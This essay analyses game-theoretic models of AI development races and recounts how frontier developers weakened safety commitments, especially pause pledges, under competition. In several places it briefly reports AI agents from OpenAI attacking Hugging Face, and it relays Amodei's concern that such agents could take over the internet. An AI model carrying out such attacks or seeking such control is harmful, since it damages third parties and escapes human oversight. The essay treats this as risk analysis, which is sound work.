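Even a company with good reasons to be careful may cut corners if it expects a rival to overtake it. The table gives hypothetical profits for one of two competing companies.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company is careless | 8 | 3 |

The company earns 2 more by being careless, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both end up careless and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful.

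Customers can change this by switching to the careful company whenever only one company is careful. Suppose enough of them switch to move 3 units of profit from the careless company to the careful one. A careful company with a careless rival then earns 4 instead of 1, and a careless company with a careful rival earns 5 instead of 8. Being careful now earns a company 1 unit more than being careless, whatever its rival does. If switching moved less than 2 units, being careless would still earn more and neither company would change.

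Now suppose the same customers give up AI instead of switching. The careless company still falls from 8 to 5, but the careful one gains nothing and stays at 1. If p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, being careful pays when

6p + 1(1 − p) > 5p + 3(1 − p),

which requires p to be above two-thirds. So people who leave a careless company do more to encourage care if they buy from a careful one, at least in this example. If they leave without switching, the companies also have to trust each other.

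Askell and colleagues identify five things that help companies cooperate: trust, a large gain when all are careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that is careless alone, and a large shared loss when nobody is careful. They add that cooperation is easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly, because a company that cuts corners today can expect its rivals to do so tomorrow.

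### A race to finish first

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an influential model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest company wins, but a disaster leaves every company with nothing.

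Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.2, that each knows the other's capability, and that both consider losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by choosing anything below 0.2. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, because then even a rival with no precautions can't pass it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader were 0.8 ahead instead of 0.3, it would be secure at a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

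A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Buying from a careful company can make the race closer, and so more dangerous, if the money helps the company catch up with a careless leader. The same money makes the race safer if the careful company is already ahead and uses its lead to take more precautions.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives customers a role, which they lack in the 2016 model because the winner takes everything whether or not anyone approves of it. In each round, two companies share a market in proportion to their speed, but a careless company may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product.

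For example, suppose a market is worth 4 units a round, precautions cost 1 unit, and careless development is 1.5 times as fast. Two careful companies get (4 ÷ 2) − 1 = 1 unit each. A careless company with a careful rival gets 4 × 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4 units if nobody finds out. If the chance of exposure is q and an exposed company earns nothing, it can expect 2.4 × (1 − q) units, which is less than 1 when q is above 58%. Customers who would refuse a careless product therefore make little difference to companies that expect to hide their carelessness most of the time.

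*To regulate or not* (2019) finds that in a very long race, companies that never take precautions are rare if the chance of either exposure or disaster is high enough. More competitors make a safe outcome less likely, because a single careless company can win the race. If each company independently had a 10% chance of being careless, the chance of at least one careless company would be 19% with two companies and 61% with nine.

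### A race with no finish line

Real developers keep releasing models, and their choices depend on what they expect rivals to do next. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after the heads of several developers had called for a slower pace.

Two companies each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Society's ability to handle AI safely sets a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. If the more advanced company's capability rises above this threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

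| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Yearly profit growth from a company's own full-speed progress | 0.6 |
| β | Yearly profit growth lost to a rival's full-speed progress | 0.2 |
| g | Speed at which safety improves | 0.5 |
| r | Rate at which the company discounts future profit | 0.5 |
| λ | Yearly hazard of disaster above the safety threshold | Varies |

In the racing strategy, both companies always develop at full speed. In the pacing strategy, when two companies are level at the safety threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it.

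Start with two companies exactly at the safety threshold, and suppose the hazard is constant whenever either is above it. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the discounted value of all their future profits is

1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)] = 1 ÷ [0.5 − (0.5 × 0.4)] = $3.33.

If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, but a disaster could end them at any time. The value is then

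1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + λ] = 1 ÷ (0.1 + λ).

Both companies earn the same whether they pace together or race together when λ is 0.2, which means about an 18% chance of disaster in a year. Above that, they earn more by pacing together.

| Yearly hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $5.00 | $3.33 | Racing |
| 0.25 | $2.86 | $3.33 | Racing and pacing |
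| 0.35 | $2.22 | $3.33 | Pacing |

This calculation compares payoffs, whereas an equilibrium requires that neither company could gain by changing its strategy while the other kept to its own. For pacing, both tests give a cutoff of 0.2, because either company can stop pacing and earn at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 0.3.

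If the hazard avoided by slowing down is between 0.2 and 0.3, both companies could be stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. If they slow down together, each loses the growth from its own extra progress but escapes the damage from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.2 a year. A leader that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α = 0.3 a year, because its rival keeps going, so it will slow down only if the hazard it avoids is greater than 0.3.

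Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If safety improved at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, pacing would be an equilibrium at hazards of 0.04 or higher, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium above 0.06. The discount rate of 0.5 is very high, but it doesn't affect either cutoff when the hazard is constant.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see a rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival releases a model. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. By their formula and the numbers above, companies can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 2.2 years at a hazard of 0.25, but only up to about four months at 0.21. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

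### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for small amounts of money. They analysed data from 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose whether to develop their technology safely and move one step forward, or unsafely and move 1.5 steps. Each round had the same payoffs as the market example above, so a player who chose the unsafe option against a safe rival earned 2.4 coins. The game lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time. The player who was ahead when it ended won 100 coins, worth £2.

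Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the lowest-risk group and about 56% in the other two, so raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no noticeable difference. In a nine-round game at the highest risk, a player who always chose the unsafe option against a careful rival would earn about 12 coins on average, while two careful players would earn 59 each.

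The paper's evidence about falling behind is weaker than its title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. A player who would choose the unsafe option half the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. But this result was barely statistically significant, it reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, and it came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. Their two preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and people's general attitude to risk, both failed.

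The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. If a player had just chosen the safe option but the opponent had not, the odds that the player would now choose the unsafe one were about 84% higher. Companies that copy each other in the same way could become careless, or stay careful if nobody cuts corners first. But the game tested only risks to the player, so it can't show how people act when strangers would suffer. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index.

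### How much does rivalry speed up AI?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster developers move when they compete than they would under a common rule. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that limited them all to the research share that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

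The estimate depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the rivalry so that developers would choose to race at that speed. The common rule would also nearly stop work on making models more capable. Racing developers in the model put half of their computing power into that work, and under the model's formula for the length of the period, they would have to cut that share to about 0.06% for the period to last 69 months.

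The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one developer alone adopts the lower research share, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds everyone. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

According to Gan, the contest for first place accounts for about two-thirds of the extra risk from racing, and most of the rest comes from each developer ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

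### What would customers change?

In these models, customer demand would matter most by changing how much a company gains from being ahead, which is α in Fudenberg and Koh's game. If customers were less eager to move to the newest model, so that α fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the two cutoffs would drop from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.15 and 0.25. At a hazard of 0.27, two companies that could have been stuck in a race would then have a reason to slow down. At the moment, customers mostly increase the reward for being ahead, because businesses tend to choose the models that perform best.

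Large customers could also require a developer, by contract, to disclose what its unreleased models can do. If rivals saw the disclosures too, they would learn of the developer's progress sooner, which would make racing in secret less profitable. Individual subscribers could favour a company that already allows independent evaluators to publish such information.

We can learn little about customers from Gan's model, because the developers' payoff leaves out what they earn from customers during the race. Computing power that serves customers isn't available for research, so higher demand could slow a developer down. But customers' money also buys more computing power, so over a few years higher demand could just as easily speed the developer up.

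The assumption that finishing first brings a lasting advantage is doubtful. The lead among AI models changes hands often, and companies that lost it in 2026 kept growing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first is worth less than developers think, they have less reason to cut corners on safety, and correcting their mistake would make everyone safer without anyone having to give anything up.

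The assumption that a disaster hurts every company equally is also doubtful, and it leads the models to overstate companies' incentive to prevent smaller disasters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down because a disaster would end their own profits, which might be true of a catastrophe on the scale of a world war. But OpenAI had record revenue in the same quarter that its models attacked Hugging Face. A company has much less reason to slow down to prevent harm that it would survive, even if that harm kills people.

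## What have developers done with their safety commitments under competition?

Developers have copied each other's easier safety commitments but weakened the most demanding one, the promise to pause, so the race to the top has been limited. Anthropic's rivals followed it in publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI has promised to match the access Anthropic gives outside evaluators. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, citing competition, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs too. Apart from the US military, customers had little visible influence on these decisions.

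### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape the law. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026.

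Rivalry is only one possible reason developers made similar safety commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with introducing the general approach, and also mentions proposals from the British, European and American governments. Anthropic's rivals could have been responding to the same influences. Staff may also have carried ideas between companies, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, though that is hard to measure.

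Regulation better explains the more recent changes. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those rules drew partly on the voluntary frameworks, so Anthropic may have influenced its rivals mainly by giving legislators a framework to draw on.

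Not every developer followed Anthropic's example. In June 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had no safety framework, almost three years after Anthropic introduced its own and despite Anthropic's rapid sales growth.

Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters for requests about biological weapons. Copying the filters is better evidence for a race to the top than publishing a policy, because filters take computing power to run and annoy customers.

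### Safety reports and outside evaluators

Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. Much of the content resembles what California and the European Union already require, so if rivals start publishing similar reports, they may be doing so because of the law.

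Anthropic still writes the reports itself. A report requires independent review only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has cut a significant amount from the public version. In February, none of its models met these conditions, although the company was running trial reviews.

Participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey has grown. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies initially showed little interest and that more than half now answer (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). But xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, stopped in 2026.

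The clearest case of one developer matching another came in September. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), Nolan reported that Anthropic would permanently allow outside evaluators to check its safety practices. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says the evaluators would have the same access as employees and could report incidents and examine models during training. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

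Altman may have wanted to keep up with Anthropic, but he had other reasons to agree. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, more American lawmakers were calling for new rules, and he said slowing AI development had been a major topic inside the company for weeks.

He promised details soon. Both companies have been expanding their use of outside evaluators, but ordinary outside testing falls well short of permanent, employee-level access. It isn't clear that OpenAI has kept the pledge, so it counts for less than the frameworks and filters that companies have actually adopted.

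### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this requirement with narrower conditions.

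| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What a careless rival could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | When its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| May 2025 | When a model in training needed better security than Anthropic had | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
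| February 2026 | When its safeguards for a "highly capable" model fall short and either it has a clear lead or all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Anthropic no longer has to delay, unless it has a clear lead |

The middle version of the competitor clause dates from October 2024, so Anthropic had made its promise conditional long before dropping it. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead.

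A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons or AI. Suppose Anthropic has built one and can't show that it is safe.

- If no competitor will have one soon, Anthropic has to delay until it can show that the model is safe or no longer has a significant lead.
- If competitors are close and all of them have strong safeguards, Anthropic has to delay until its own are at least as good.
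- If competitors are close and one of them is careless, Anthropic doesn't have to delay.

The third case seems most likely, because the leading developer changes often and at least one close competitor will probably be careless. Anthropic has therefore promised to delay mainly when it would lose little by delaying.

Anthropic's new policy includes one commitment that supports a race to the top. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

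Anthropic also weakened some other promises. It once planned to protect its most advanced models' weights against theft by hostile governments, but this is now a recommendation for the whole industry. It had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain how it had made the risks acceptable. The equivalent threshold is now a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and the explanation is only an industry recommendation. In May 2025, the month it introduced its third level of safeguards, Anthropic dropped the requirement that security at that level stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by outsiders was the bigger danger. But Williams and Freund point out that the 2026 policy didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

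Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while careless companies continued, those companies would set the pace. This extends its original bet that careful developers should be at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

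Anthropic also had practical reasons. Tests couldn't establish whether its models had become dangerous in biology, and a laboratory trial took so long that better models were released before it finished. Anthropic had met its third level of safeguards at a reasonable cost, but the think tank RAND considered the strongest security standard "currently not possible". A promise to pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

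Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the AI Safety Index's panel, said that companies once promised to release systems only with suitable safeguards and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

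Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worried that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report, this would attract much less attention than a pause, and that other developers would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

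Their argument is a reasonable defence of rewriting the policy, but it doesn't support the claim that Anthropic's example leads other developers to raise their standards. Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. It conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei later did, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for mandatory outside tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as regulators inspect aircraft. These proposals go well beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported.

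### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found similar changes at other developers. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and its leaders can override its internal safety advisers. The institute reports that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had also retreated. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat in particular for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

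The panel's and the institute's strong views on AI risk matter less here than for the grades, because anyone can compare two versions of a public policy.

Competitor clauses can undermine each other. Suppose two developers each promise strong safeguards unless the other drops them. If one wrongly suspects that the other has dropped its safeguards, it can drop its own, which frees the other to do the same without either breaking its promise. An auditor who could confirm that both safeguards were still in place would make such clauses much safer.

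OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, even though their safety promises had become weaker. Developers can be more careful than their policies require, but outsiders can't count on it, and employees and journalists can't hold a company to an unwritten intention.

The companies also differ on regulation. The panel found Anthropic's engagement mostly constructive but Google "largely uncooperative on policy". It criticised OpenAI for opposing California's safety law and for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. If the companies generally competed on safety, OpenAI and Google would have more reason to match Anthropic's support for regulation.

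### The end of the bans on military work

OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all dropped restrictions on military work in just over a year. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, and Anthropic said it would supply Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

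Competition for contracts probably contributed. xAI offers the military its models "without ideological constraints", and Mistral promotes its defence work as supporting European independence while disclaiming responsibility for how customers use it. A military buyer that dislikes one developer's limits can therefore go to another. But the companies also faced the same political pressure and new demand, so similar timing doesn't show that they were copying each other.

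Anthropic began national security work early, which weakens the idea that it sets a higher standard. The index's reviewers praised its "good hard red lines" on issues such as domestic surveillance but criticised its military engagements. After the strike on the school in Minab, which reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said that using Claude there wouldn't have violated the company's limits, because a human made the final decision. Those limits rule out some of the worst uses but still allow a great deal of warfare.

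The panel also cited staff dissent at Google DeepMind over military contracts, as well as complaints of retaliation. Tegmark told Axios that the companies' positions had changed a great deal since their earlier bans.

### Attempts to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that each can verify. None of the three companies offered to slow down or pause first, or defined what would start or end the pause.

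Employees at frontier developers then put pressure on their own companies with a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). Almost a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

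1. Outside evaluators get permanent access to developers.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help if necessary.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which he admitted would be much harder.

Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. That step makes it harder to race in secret, but it doesn't limit anyone's speed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

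On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and reports that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. An auditor could make each company more careful, but the accord does little about competitive pressure if signatories can ignore it without penalty. None of the four companies without a safety framework signed.

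By November Amodei was concentrating more on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for new laws and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 that month, which scored seven points higher on the Intelligence Index than the company's best model had in October. Much of the work on it must have come before the September essay, so models released in 2027 will be a better test of whether anyone has slowed down.

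Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind these appeals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that by competing at the frontier to spread good practices, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster. He considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate. He adds that Amodei admits a company could influence the others from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing its influence, which weakens its case for keeping up no matter what.

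### Which customers influenced these decisions?

Individual subscribers probably had no effect on the pause pledges. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic discussed competitors, governments and technical difficulties, but not customers. Three days after the policy took effect, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became front-page news and Claude's downloads jumped. New users were rewarding Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use, and many of them had probably never heard of the promise to pause that it had dropped that week.

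Businesses didn't visibly punish the company either, and its sales grew rapidly that quarter. A customer that cared about the pledge could have made its contract depend on it, but there is no sign that any large customer did.

The US military is the one customer that clearly tried to change a developer's commitments, and it wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic gave up all but two of its limits on military use and refused to drop those two.

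Amodei mostly credits job applicants for the race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals almost always take more interest in the practice after a few people have done this, and that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. He stands to benefit from this account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants give the reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, it makes sense that an experienced researcher would have more influence than a subscriber, because developers compete hard for the few such people and know why each one turned them down.
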